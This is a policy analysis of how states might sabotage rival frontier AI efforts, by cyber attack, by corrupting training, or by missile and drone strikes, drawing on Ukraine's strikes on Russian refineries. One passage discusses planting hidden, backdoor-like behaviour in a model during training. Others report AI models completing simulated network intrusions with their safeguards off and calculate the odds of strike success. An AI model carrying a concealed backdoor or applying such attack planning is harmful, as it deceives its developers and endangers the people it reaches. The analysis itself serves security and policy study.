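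The developer's know-how would be even harder to erase. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes how such knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and how some of it can be shared in a brief conversation. RAND's concern is that this makes methods hard to keep secret, but it also means an attacker could not wipe them out by destroying files.

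Recovery takes longer if nobody has rehearsed it. Bloomberg Government reports that companies have had few opportunities to practice switching their work from one data center to another.

### Why the effects tend to fade

A cyber attack that stops a cluster also reveals the intrusion to the defender. Investigators then look for the way in, disconnect the affected systems and fix the flaw, and other companies that use the same software can fix it too. A second attack through the same flaw may therefore not work at all, whereas a second missile of the same type will usually work about as well as the first.

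*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question for any system of mutual deterrence. A simplified example suggests how hard this would be. Suppose each attack stops a rival's whole effort for two weeks, and after each one the defender has a probability q of shutting the attacker out for good. The attacker can then expect to make 1/q attacks and stop work for a total of 2/q weeks, or four weeks if q is one half. To stop work for six months in total, the attacker would need 13 successful attacks on average, so it would have to keep or regain access after 12 of every 13 attacks.

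Growth also makes old access less useful. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70 percent of the chips now running were installed in the past year. An attacker who spent that year getting into particular sites would have missed most of the current chips, unless access to the company's wider network also gave access to the new sites.

Sabotage can also deprive the attacker of a source of intelligence, because the defender may find and close the access the attacker's spies were using. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report for the security firm Gladstone AI, describes a scenario in which China watches an American laboratory until superintelligence is close, copies what it needs, and only then begins deniable sabotage. This timing would make sense because a short interruption delays a nearby goal more than a distant one. But the attacker would have to judge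 the moment correctly, and its access would have to last until then.

The precautions a developer takes after an attack can add to the delay. Disconnecting systems, vetting staff and checking every change to the code slow research. If new security rules reduced a developer's rate of progress by 10 percent for a year, the developer would end the year about five weeks behind. That could exceed the time lost in the original attack, although the same rules would make the next attack harder.

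### Corrupted training and lost trust

Corruption means altering the data, code, calculations or weights so that a model turns out worse or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. The cluster keeps running, so there may be no alarm. Signs can include disappointing test scores, a training run that progresses differently from earlier ones, or a calculation that gives a different answer when repeated, but ordinary faults can cause all of these too.

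Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage could be mistaken for bad luck, while Abecassis expects developers to notice it. Each may be right about a different kind of attack. Developers' existing measurements should reveal corruption that makes a model much worse. Slight corruption may go undetected but would usually do little damage. The exception is a change that hardly affects test scores but could still do serious damage, such as a hidden behavior that appears only in rare circumstances.

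The delay depends mainly on how long the corruption goes unnoticed. The developer has to return to a version saved before the corruption began, so it needs old checkpoints as well as the latest one, and records of the data and code that went into them. Suppose a developer's compute grows 3.3-fold a year and it has to redo all the work done since the corruption began, using the same share of its chips as before. This takes about 10 weeks if it discovers the problem after three months, and about 16 weeks if it discovers it after six. Neither figure includes the time needed to find the cause, which could add weeks or months if nobody knew which saved versions were clean.

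The damage could spread beyond one run. Researchers might abandon a good method because a corrupted experiment made it look bad. Developers also often use one model to write code or to produce training data for the next model, so an investigation would have to cover everything the suspect model had contributed to.

Delaney points out that China might insert a hidden function into an American model, or claim to have done so. Either could make the United States unwilling to use the model for sensitive military work. The developer could compare the weights with an offline copy to see whether anyone had altered them after training, but that would not rule out tampering during training. No known test can prove that a large model has no hidden behavior.

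Loss of trust would probably delay some uses much more than others. A government might keep a suspect model out of military command systems for a year while researchers continued using it for experiments, with people or other models checking its work. A false claim would also become less effective each time the attacker repeated it without evidence.

### How well AI laboratories are protected

Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory staff, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They concluded in April 2025 that all the leading American laboratories were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party had access to them. A former OpenAI researcher told them of two serious security flaws that had gone unfixed for months. Several researchers said security had improved over the previous year but was still far too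 weak to stop a state.

Outsiders cannot check the most serious of these claims, because the sources are anonymous and Harris and Harris redacted many details. They also argue for much greater government involvement in protecting AI research. Even if they are right about penetration, China may not be able to disable a laboratory, because a spy who can read research documents may have no way to change a training run. Still, a saboteur also needs access, and the report is evidence that a determined state could probably get some.

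The usual scale for laboratory security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, and has five levels. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 most standard operations by the most capable states, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations. An expert who works with the laboratories told Harris and Harris that level 4 would take at least 18 months to two years to reach, so a developer that started in early 2025 would have reached it in late 2026 at the earliest. Level 5 would almost certainly require new data centers, and the first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026.

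These levels measure protection against theft of the weights. Harris and Harris note that the levels do not cover attacks meant to disable or destroy computing equipment. Some measures, such as vetting staff and limiting outside connections, protect against both. But a developer could keep its weights secret and still depend on a poorly protected cooling system. Many data center components come from China, and Harris and Harris worry that a manufacturer could tamper with them before delivery. They expect moving production to the United States or its allies would take years.

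Data center companies have said little publicly about their security. Amazon Web Services declined to comment when Bloomberg Government asked about it in April 2026, pointing instead to its page of service notices, and the industry's main association did not respond. The Trump administration had given no sign that it wanted security rules specific to data centers, which left the owners to set their own. Much less is public about security at Chinese laboratories, so this evidence does not show whether sabotage would be easier for the United States or for China.

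Some supporters of MAIM might not want laboratories to be fully secure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains that the arrangement needs security strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage each other. The range of security levels that meets both conditions may be narrow. Intelligence officials told Harris and Harris that states often train or support non-state groups, which can then use methods that most analysts associate with governments.

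### How AI is changing attack and defense

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on November 24, 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found attackers working faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but exploiting familiar weaknesses. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

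Evidence emerged a week later that the best models can also defeat stronger defenses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which two OpenAI models had to break into a simulated network. In April, a model had for the first time completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. The new network had better security, and its designers had not planted a way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, with their safeguards against misuse switched off. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with its fastest run taking five hours.

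These results challenge part of Maschmeyer's argument in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (April 2026). He argued that AI makes attackers more efficient but not much more effective, because it is good at detection and poor at deception. He expected defenders to gain most when the stakes are high, since large organizations have more data for AI to analyze. One of his examples was a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 targets in 2025. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but the group got into only a few of the targets.

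Maschmeyer's example still matters because a saboteur needs to get into particular systems, while a criminal can be content with a few successes out of 30. The December test weakens his view that AI struggles with the more complex stages of an attack. It is less informative about whether an AI could stay hidden for months inside a company that was looking for it, as corrupting a training run might require.

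Defenders are also moving faster. According to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October alone. A state that saves up a secret flaw for a crisis now runs a greater risk that someone will fix it first. But AI can help the state find another, and many organizations install fixes slowly. An NCSC official expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defenses are not yet reliable. Unlike most victims, frontier developers can use their newest models for defense before anyone outside has them.

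### Cyber and kinetic attack compared

| | Cyber attack | Kinetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likely delay | Days or weeks if the defender notices quickly; possibly months for hidden corruption | Months for a badly damaged campus; years for a destroyed fab |
| Certainty | Low, because the defender may close the access at any time | Higher if the weapon gets through, though the damage is hard to judge from outside |
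| Attribution | Often slow and disputed | Usually quick for missiles, slower for covert sabotage |
| Risk of escalation | Lower, unless the effects are severe | High, especially for strikes on a rival's homeland |

The delays in the table are judgments based on the cases and calculations above. No state is publicly known to have seriously delayed a frontier AI effort by cyber attack. A successful covert operation might never become public, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such an attack cannot succeed.

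Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make cyber attacks harder to attribute, because it could imitate another country's coding style and habits. Anonymity protects an attacker from retaliation but makes the attack less useful as a warning, because a government that thinks its cluster failed by accident has no reason to slow down. In a race between two states, though, the victim would suspect its rival even without proof, and could blame that rival for a real accident.

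States already tolerate a good deal of hacking, so Delaney puts cyber attack at the bottom of his ladder of possible measures. But that tolerance has limits, and Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack. Maschmeyer worries that if better defenses make small operations futile, some states may gamble on a single dramatic one.

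Stronger network security could push a determined rival from cyber attacks to physical force. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favor MAIM might prefer laboratories not to reach level 5, since a rival that can still use cyber attacks has less reason to turn to missiles. But this only works if cyber attacks can delay the defender enough to satisfy the rival. If they delayed the defender by just a few weeks, a government that believed its survival was at stake would still have a reason to consider a strike.

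## What Ukraine's long-range drone strikes on Russia achieved

Since early 2024, Ukraine has sent drones against oil refineries, ports and air bases far inside Russia. This is the best-documented recent campaign against large, fixed, technically complex sites deep in a nuclear-armed state. By November 2026 Russian oil refining had fallen to levels last seen in 1998–1999, according to estimates from the analytics firm Kpler cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine’s strikes on refineries revert Russian oil refining to past levels*. Ukraine took almost three years to do this much damage, and Russia was still fighting.

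### How the campaign grew

Ukrainian drones hit 11 refining sites in the first months of 2024, the IEA reported at the time. Few of those plants were attacked regularly. Only the refineries in Krasnodar and Rostov, near the Ukrainian border, were close enough for light, cheap drones to hit repeatedly, according to the Carnegie Endowment analysis *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia's Oil Refining Capacity?* (Vakulenko, 2025).

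By late summer 2025, Ukraine's drones were flying farther, carrying more explosive and attacking more often. In August and September they hit the Volgograd refinery four times and reached Salavat, about 1,400 kilometers from the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv, twice. In November 2026 they attacked refineries in Perm, about 1,600 kilometers from Kharkiv, and Omsk, about 2,500 kilometers from it. *From Rostov to Perm, Ukraine's drones attacked 15 Russian refineries in November* (Zoria, 2026) concluded that the drones could now reach every part of Russia's refining industry.

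Ukraine attacked refineries 26 times in August and September 2025 and 26 more times in April and May 2026. In August 2026 it made at least 22 attacks, the most in any month of the war to that point. Drones attacked 16 major refineries between October 30 and November 25, according to a Reuters count in Meduza's *Russia’s gasoline output fell by a quarter in November* (2026).

The number of drones Ukraine launched and the share Russia stopped are much harder to establish. Russia's defense ministry announces how many drones it says it shot down, such as 158 in one night at the start of September 2024 and 337 in one night in March 2025. According to its data, the largest overnight attack of the war came in mid-November 2026. But the ministry has an obvious reason to make its defenses look good, and it does not normally say how many drones got through, so an interception rate can't be calculated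 from its figures.

*Russian Oil Sector Battered but Not Broken by Ukrainian Air Attacks* (Vakulenko, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the drone maker Firepoint was producing about 100 of its long-range drones a day, and that about 10 percent of them reached their targets. If Ukraine launched them all, around 300 a month would get through. Press reports have put the price of one drone at about $55,000, so Ukraine would spend roughly $550,000 for each one that arrived, counting those lost on the way. That is still less than the price of a typical Western cruise missile, so an attacker with such drones can keep striking even if it loses nine out of ten.

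### Capacity hit, capacity offline and output lost

Headlines about the campaign often confuse three quantities. Capacity hit is the total capacity of every plant that drones have attacked, even if the attack only set fire to a storage tank. Capacity offline is the capacity that is not working at a given moment. Lost output is how much less fuel Russia makes, and it is usually the smallest of the three.

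In autumn 2025, industry analysts estimated that Russia was refining just under 5 million barrels of oil a day, and gasoline output had fallen by about 10 percent. Some news outlets claimed that Russia had lost 38 percent of its refining capacity, which would have left it refining about 4 million barrels a day. Vakulenko traced the 38 percent to the 16 refineries that Ukraine had attacked in August and September, which had a combined nominal capacity of 123 million tonnes a year, out of a national total of 327 million. But most of them had kept working at least in part, and some had already finished repairs. Russia also never refines more than about 270 million tonnes a year, so about a sixth of its capacity is idle even in peacetime.

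Refinery design also reduces the loss. A refinery first distills crude oil, then treats and converts the results into fuel that meets market standards. Russian refineries tend to have more distillation capacity than their later stages can use, so losing one of two identical distillation units might cut gasoline output by 30 percent instead of 50 percent.

The table compares three phases of the campaign. The 2024 figures come from the IEA, as reported by the shipping news service TradeWinds. The later figures come from Vakulenko, Kpler and the Reuters sources quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say*.

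| Period | Capacity of the plants hit | Worst moment | Average refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Over 2 million barrels a day, about 30% of the national total | Over 0.8 million barrels a day wholly or partly shut | No comparable figure |
| August–September 2025 | 38% of the national total | No comparable figure | Up to 9% below July |
| November 2026 | Over 60% of the national total | 45% below late October | 24% below October |

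By November 2026, the share of output Russia had lost was closer to the share of refining capacity hit, but still smaller. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in mid-November that 55 percent of Russia's refining capacity was out of action, according to YAC News' *Ukraine strikes 11 Russian refineries in 18 days* (2026). The Reuters sources put the figure at 54 percent, but they were counting the full capacity of every refinery the attacks had affected, not all of which had stopped. Russia was processing about 400,000 tonnes a day, down from just over 700,000 in late October. Nominal capacity was 930,000 tonnes a day, so the new strikes had removed about a third of it.

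Monthly averages also depend on when the damage happens. On November 18, the Reuters sources put average refining for the month so far only 5 to 10 percent below the September and October levels, because the plants had stopped one after another. Kpler's estimate for the full month was much lower, at 3.2 million barrels a day against 4.2 million in October, probably in part because more plants were out for the whole second half of November.

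Counts of broken equipment can also mislead. IIR Energy (2026), which tracks outages at industrial plants, estimated that unplanned shutdowns took an average of 4.27 million barrels a day of Russian refining capacity offline in July and 3.8 million in August. The July figure would have left little more than 2 million barrels a day of working capacity, yet Kpler estimated that Russia refined 3.8 million barrels a day over the summer. The gap may arise because the two firms treat plants running at reduced rates differently. Still, refining in July was at its lowest in more than two decades, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Refining Falls to 24-Year Low After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2026).

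In late September, Russia classified its remaining public data on refinery output. Outsiders now rely on industry sources, tanker movements and satellite images of fires. Ukraine's planners presumably find it harder to judge which plants are worth hitting again.

### Drones against repair crews

Vakulenko describes Russia's fuel supply as a race between Ukrainian drones and Russian repair teams, and estimates of daily refining suggest that each side has been ahead at different times. The estimates come from several firms, so small differences between them mean little.

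| Date | Oil refined (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5.3 |
| Late March 2026, after a quieter winter | 5.2 |
| April–May 2026, low point | 4.5 |
| Summer 2026, average | 3.8 |
| End of October 2026, after a lull | 5.0 |
| Mid-November 2026 | 3.0 |

Russian refining recovered whenever the attacks eased. Ukraine made fewer strikes in January 2026, and S&P Global estimated that drone damage was keeping only about 7 percent of capacity offline. The estimate rose to 12 percent a month later, as strikes picked up again. On October 11, President Trump announced an energy ceasefire that neither side acknowledged, and Ukrainian strikes eased for about two weeks. If refining was still near its summer average when the lull began, it rose by about 0.4 million barrels a day each week until the end of the month. It then fell by about 0.7 million barrels a day each week during the first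 three weeks of renewed attacks, even though Russian crews were still making repairs.

Repair time depends on what the drones damage. The Volgograd refinery, attacked on August 13 and 14, 2025, was fully operating again by August 25. Most plants that Ukraine hit in 2024 and 2025 recovered within weeks. By 2026, the drones were doing more damage to the complex units that turn distilled oil into motor fuel. The IEA estimated in September that replacing such units could take six to eight months, according to BlackSeaNews' *Росія може залишитися без 30% нафтопереробки на півтора року*.

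Sanctions are a major reason repairs take longer, because many of the parts come from abroad. Russia can get some of them through intermediaries, but the IEA found that delivery times were growing. In *Running on empty*, an August analysis for The Insider, Voloshin (2026) judged that repairs were falling behind new damage and expected refining to stay 10 to 15 percent below its 2020–2024 level even in the best case.

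Repeated strikes are more effective when repairs are slow. In August and September 2025, Ukraine hit one refinery about every three weeks. At that pace, a plant that shuts down completely after each hit would run about half the time if it took 11 days to restart, and would never run if it took three weeks. Most plants fared better because they kept running in part, but this example shows how much an attacker gains if sanctions double repair times.

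It also fits what happened at several refineries in 2026. *Hitting diesel* (Voloshin 2026) reports that the Volgograd plant stopped refining on November 13 for the fourth time that year. The main refinery in Perm was about to finish repairing damage from August when drones hit it again on September 25. In the last week of August alone, IIR Energy recorded three repeat strikes that delayed restarts.

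Damage may also accumulate in equipment that still works. Each emergency shutdown and restart cools and reheats the metal, and hurried repairs leave it weaker. By June 2026, Ukraine had attacked the Ryazan refinery 15 times, and Vakulenko did not know how close such plants were to failing. The IEA thought constant strikes and piecemeal repairs were probably wearing down the whole system.

Forecasters have repeatedly been too optimistic about Russia's recovery. In October 2025, the IEA expected the strikes to hold refining down until at least mid-2026, according to Rigzone's *IEA Sees Drone Strikes Suppressing Russia Refinery Runs to Mid-2026*. By mid-2026, refining had fallen further. In September 2026, the agency forecast about 4 million barrels a day for the next 18 months, 30 percent below the pre-invasion level. The November average was a fifth below that forecast. Engineers can estimate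 how long repairs will take, but forecasting output also requires guessing how often the attacker will strike again.

### How Russia kept fuel flowing

Russia began with a large surplus of oil products, exporting more than half of what it made. It produced almost twice as much diesel as it used, but only 16 percent more gasoline. In July 2026 the government halted all diesel exports to protect domestic supplies, according to *Russia bans diesel exports amid Ukrainian drone strikes* (Nilsen, 2026). The government later extended the ban to the end of January 2027, with some exceptions.

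In October, Russia produced between 160,000 and 180,000 tonnes of diesel a day, at least a quarter less than in March but still more than its own consumption, which averages roughly 125,000 to 150,000 tonnes a day over a year. Until November, therefore, the strikes mostly reduced diesel exports. The coming winter was a greater worry, because Russia makes relatively little diesel that still flows at −30°C.

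Gasoline ran short sooner. The government had let companies sell a lower grade as if it met the usual standard, which supplied the domestic market with fuel previously exported as a raw material for chemicals. At least one large refinery appears to have moved planned construction work forward from the summer, when demand peaks. In November, Russia produced 2.5 million tonnes of gasoline, while demand was up to 3.1 million. It imported about 500,000 tonnes of fuel by sea and from Belarus, most of it gasoline, which filled much of the gap.

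Drivers still noticed shortages. According to an app that collects customer reports, the share of filling stations with gasoline fell from 90 percent on November 10 to 49 percent on November 29. National totals do not show whether fuel is where it is needed. By June, drones had damaged all the refineries that supply Moscow by pipeline, and railways could not easily make up the lost deliveries. Government policy made the shortages worse. Russia subsidizes gasoline sold by its own companies, which keeps prices too low for Belarus's state oil company to sell there at a profit.

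Russia was less successful at keeping the drones out. Refineries put up nets and improvised covers, similar to defenses that have worked at the front. Vakulenko thought the attacker had the advantage, because Ukraine can send drones to a poorly protected refinery faster than Russia can move air defenses there. In June 2026 drones got through even the heavy defenses around Moscow. The IEA reported that Ukraine was overloading the defenses of single sites by attacking them in several waves, and that its accuracy seemed to be improving.

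The strikes had mixed results when measured against Ukraine's wider aims. A later Carnegie study by Vakulenko, based on traffic accidents, suggested that gasoline consumption over the summer fell materially but not disastrously. The intelligence firm Stratfor judged the disruption unlikely to make the Kremlin scale down its war effort in the short term. The strikes hurt refining far more than crude oil production, which the IEA expected to average 8.7 million barrels a day in 2026, down from 9.2 million in 2025. Russia could often export the crude it could not refine.

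Russia earned €754 million a day from fossil fuel exports in October 2026, the most since December 2022, according to Wickenden (2026), *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*. This shows that an attack can cut the output of the plants it hits while the enemy makes up the money elsewhere. It does not prove that the campaign cost Russia little, because the war in the Persian Gulf had pushed up fuel prices and Ukraine's strikes had eased for part of the month.

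### Operation Spiderweb

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with 117 small drones. It launched them from inside Russia after about a year and a half of preparation. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine, well beyond the range of the drones Ukraine was then launching from its own territory.

The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including a third of those Russia uses to launch cruise missiles, and done about $7 billion of damage. American officials soon told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10, and independent analysts who studied satellite images found around a dozen wrecks. Russia admitted several aircraft had caught fire, but a deputy foreign minister said they were damaged, not destroyed, and that Russia would restore them.

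Part of the disagreement is again about what to count. A drone with a small warhead can destroy a fully fueled bomber, or it can leave a hole in a wing that mechanics patch in a few weeks. Satellite images show burned-out aircraft but often miss lighter damage, so the count of wrecks probably understates the number of aircraft hit. But some of the aircraft in the SBU's count, including old radar planes, may not have been fit to fly before the attack.

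Even the lower estimate was a serious loss, because Russia cannot replace most of these aircraft. It stopped building the two main types destroyed, the Tu-95MS and the Tu-22M3, in the early 1990s. The only long-range bomber it still makes is the larger Tu-160, and it makes very few. Russia had about 120 long-range bombers, so losing 10 permanently reduced the fleet by roughly 8 percent. Russia can take parts from stored aircraft to repair the damaged ones, but the supply is limited.

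Russia responded by moving bombers to more remote bases, some in the Far East and the Arctic, and by moving them between bases more often. It also built more shelters at its air bases, mostly for fighters, because a shelter big enough for a Tu-95, which has a 50-meter wingspan, is expensive. Keeping bombers farther from Ukraine makes them safer, but it lengthens each mission and wears out old airframes sooner.

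The bombers remained useful despite these measures. Within a week of the attack, Russia was again firing large numbers of drones and missiles at Ukrainian cities, including air-launched cruise missiles. It had more bombers than it needed for such raids, so losing 10 reduced its reserves more than its rate of fire. The loss will affect Russia later, as its remaining aircraft age.

Spiderweb did more lasting damage in a day than many of the refinery strikes did in months, because it hit aircraft that Russia no longer knows how to make in quantity or has no factory to build. It would also be difficult to repeat, whereas Ukraine can hit a refinery again the next month. Spiderweb took 18 months to prepare and relied on surprise, and Russia now has guards and investigators looking for similar plots.

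### Why Russia did not use nuclear weapons

Bombers are part of Russia's nuclear forces. Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to an attack on military sites if losing them would disrupt its ability to retaliate. Spiderweb came closer to meeting that condition than any other Ukrainian attack had, but Russia responded to it, and to every refinery strike since, with conventional weapons.

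That is some evidence that a nuclear power can absorb serious attacks on its own territory without using its nuclear weapons. But several features of this war made restraint easier. The two countries had already been fighting for more than three years when Ukraine launched Spiderweb, and Ukraine had extended the reach of its strikes gradually. Russia could also be sure that the raid was not the start of a nuclear attack, because Ukraine had no nuclear weapons. Russia's land-based and submarine-based nuclear missiles were untouched, so it could still retaliate against anyone.

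A peacetime strike on another nuclear power would lack most of these features. The victim would have to decide whether the attack was over or only starting, possibly with some of its warning systems or communications disrupted. The attacker's missiles could reach the victim's capital within about half an hour.

### What carries over to AI sites

Small warheads often damage a large site without destroying it. In spring 2026, two weeks of strikes on the Baltic oil port of Ust-Luga hit 16 of its 54 storage tanks but severely damaged only five. Shipments stopped for two weeks. By the second half of April, Russia's seaborne oil exports had rebounded to about half a million barrels a day above their average for the previous three years. In November, the Omsk refinery caught fire but did not report a shutdown for repairs.

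These proportions would not hold for a data center. A refinery is full of fuel, so a small warhead can start a large fire, but its steel towers and tanks are sturdy. A data hall contains much less fuel, but its equipment is far more delicate, as Amazon's losses in the Gulf showed.

Concentration makes both oil refining and AI development more vulnerable to attack. In 2020, one Russian refinery replaced its many older processing units with two large, modern ones, which was sensible in peacetime. In June 2026, drones hit both new units within a week. AI developers put many chips on one campus for similar efficiency reasons.

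The largest difference from oil refining is that an AI effort's computing capacity grows quickly. From April through November 2026, Russia refined about 23 percent less oil than it would have at its late-March rate, if September was about as bad as October. It therefore lost a little under two months of output over eight months of attacks. Suppose an AI effort lost the same share of its computing for eight months, while its compute grew 3.3-fold a year and it needed a fixed total amount of calculation to reach its goal. If the attacks then stopped and every cluster returned to full work, it would be about five weeks late in reaching a goal it would otherwise have reached at the end of the eight months. Most of the calculation would have come from chips installed near the end of the period, and those would have lost only 23 percent of their time, however long the attacks had been going on.

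That estimate assumes that AI clusters recover as refineries do. Burned chips, unlike cracked pipes, cannot be repaired, so a defender that could not buy new ones would be left without replacements, like the Russian air force after Spiderweb. The delay would also grow if the attacks held up deliveries or construction. The refinery strikes provide no evidence about that effect, because Russia was only trying to restore the capacity it had lost.

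## Whether the United States or China could reach the other's AI sites

Ukraine's longest refinery strikes covered about 2,500 kilometers, most of it over Russian territory. Shanghai is more than 10,000 kilometers from Los Angeles. The United States has bombers and submarines that can carry conventional weapons that far, so it could probably hit several known Chinese sites. China could hit few of the large sites on the American mainland unless it used missiles built for nuclear war. It can easily reach Taiwan, though, where TSMC makes most of America's AI processors.

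### What each side could send

The Chinese entries below follow the Pentagon's annual reports on China's military, and the American ones are public force totals.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | About 140, of which about 20 are stealthy; with refueling, they can reach China from American soil | An older medium-range type that can threaten Guam with cruise missiles; a long-range stealth bomber is in development |
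| Submarines | About 50 attack submarines, most with cruise missiles that fly some 1,600 km, and a few converted submarines that carry up to 154 missiles each | A small but growing number that can fire at targets on land |
| Land-based conventional missiles | Few, and dependent on bases in allied countries | Most of a stock of about 3,000 missiles for targets in Asia and the western Pacific; one newer type can fly up to 8,000 km |

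American bombers have the range to reach AI sites in China, but long flights take a great deal of support. In June 2025, seven B-2 stealth bombers flew from Missouri to Iran and back in about 37 hours. The operation involved more than 125 aircraft and struck three nuclear sites, after Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defense. China's air defenses are far stronger, and tanker aircraft would have to refuel the bombers within reach of Chinese fighters and missiles.

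Bases closer to China would shorten the flights. But Japan, the Philippines or Australia would have to agree to an attack launched from their territory, and China could hit many of those bases within minutes. Submarines need no such permission and are hard to find. However, they normally have to return to port to reload their missiles, so they are better suited to a first strike than to a long campaign.

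China has plenty of missiles, but nearly all of them fall far short of the American mainland. Its missile with a range of 8,000 kilometers could reach Alaska, Hawaii and part of the northwestern United States, but many of the new AI campuses are in the Midwest and South. Chinese bombers flew near Alaska in July 2024, but they were on a joint patrol with Russian bombers and reportedly took off from a Russian base. A Chinese submarine would have to cross the Pacific past American and allied sensors.

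Launching drones covertly from inside the rival's country avoids the problem of distance, as Ukraine showed when it attacked Russian bombers this way. That raid took about 18 months to prepare. An attack on dozens of data centers would need more teams, and finding one team could alert the authorities to the rest. If 20 teams each run a 3 percent risk of discovery before the attack, there is a 46 percent chance that the authorities find at least one. China would probably find it easier to hide such teams in the United States than the United States would in China, where the state watches foreigners more closely.

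### Why the two attacks are different problems

The United States would have fewer chips to destroy than China would, since China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, but those chips would be hard to find. Outsiders have verified very few large Chinese sites, and an attacker that can locate only 40 percent of a rival's compute can destroy at most 40 percent, however good its weapons are.

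China's newer sites may be easier to find but harder to reach. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, noted in *胡锡进：美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域“拼命”的那股邪劲* (2026) that American media have repeatedly reported that China is building large data centers in its thinly populated north and northwest. Parts of the northwest are well over 2,000 kilometers from the sea, beyond the range of most cruise missiles fired from ships or submarines. Bombers would have to fly deep into Chinese airspace to reach sites there. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly plans to add five to six gigawatts of computing capacity in Inner Mongolia, according to a headline listed beside the Taiwanese news outlet 愛傳媒's article *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026). That is more power than the five largest American campuses have today, so China's compute could become more concentrated as it moves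 inland.

The United States is also trying to learn more about Chinese companies. According to Hu, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said on September 8, 2026, that private Chinese firms in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate targets for American spies. Spies inside a developer or its suppliers could warn the United States that an attack would miss most of the developer's chips.

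China would have little trouble finding American AI campuses, but there are many of them. The five largest average about 4 percent of American AI compute each, so China would have to destroy at least 13 campuses, and probably many more, to eliminate half of the country's compute.

According to a 2026 model of attacks on AI compute, an American attack would be enormously difficult and a Chinese one almost infeasible. China would have to destroy significantly more targets with a military much less able to fight far from home.

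That conclusion seems right for missiles and bombers today, but it may not last. A Chinese stealth bomber with intercontinental range, or a large stock of conventional missiles that could reach the whole United States, would remove much of the protection that distance now gives American sites. China has had little reason to build such weapons for attacking data centers, so its present forces are a poor guide to what it could build in five or ten years if it made this a priority.

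### Why the number of targets matters

By the same model's estimate, a serious attack would involve several dozen targets, counting chip plants as well as data centers. Each target may have several buildings that the attacker would have to hit separately.

Suppose an attacker strikes 40 sites and has a 90 percent chance of disabling each one. On average it disables 36, but the chance that it disables all 40 is 0.9 to the 40th power, or about 1.5 percent. To have even a 50 percent chance of disabling all of them, it would need a success rate of 98.3 percent at each site.

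The requirement is stricter when each site has several buildings. If a site has four buildings and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of disabling each, it has only a 66 percent chance of disabling all four. To raise that to 90 percent, it would need a 97.4 percent chance at each building. Shared power or cooling can help the attacker, since losing it may stop all four buildings at once, but the chips would survive.

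An attacker can improve its odds by sending more weapons. The table gives the number needed for at least a 90 percent chance of disabling each building. The numbers are based on 160 buildings (four at each of 40 sites) and on each weapon succeeding or failing independently.

| Chance that one weapon arrives and disables its building | Weapons per building | Weapons for 160 buildings |
|---|---|---|
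| 70% | 2 | 320 |
| 50% | 4 | 640 |
| 30% | 7 | 1,120 |
| 10% | 22 | 3,520 |

The last row uses the share of Ukraine's cheap long-range drones that reportedly reached their targets. The United States would need dozens of stealth bomber flights to deliver the 640 weapons in the second row. It has only about 20 stealth bombers, and some of them would be unready to fly or needed for other missions in a war with China.

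These calculations treat failures as independent, but a single problem can make an attack fail at many sites. The attacker may have misjudged the rival's air defenses, or a software fault may affect every missile of one type. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the plan works well, with a 95 percent success rate at each site, and a 10 percent chance of a general problem that cuts the rate to 45 percent. The average success rate is still 90 percent. The chance of disabling all 40 sites rises to about 12 percent, but the chance of disabling fewer than 30 rises much more, from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 10. A government would therefore be wrong to take much comfort from an average of 36 disabled sites, especially if it had never tried such an attack.

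An early attack would have to hit fewer sites, but the attacker's leaders would have less evidence that the rival's AI is dangerous enough to justify a war. By the time they have that evidence, the rival will probably have many more chips in more places.

### When partial success is enough

How much the surviving sites matter depends on what the attacker wants. If the aim is to reduce the rival's total compute, disabling 36 of the 40 sites is nearly as effective as disabling all of them. If the 40 sites hold 70 percent of the rival's compute in equal shares, losing 36 leaves it with 37 percent of what it had, and losing all 40 leaves it with 30 percent.

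Partial success can also be enough if the attacker only wants to keep its lead for a while. A state that is a few months ahead might settle for slowing its rival through the next one or two generations of models. It would have to stay out of reach of retaliation, or at least recover from it sooner than its rival recovered from the attack.

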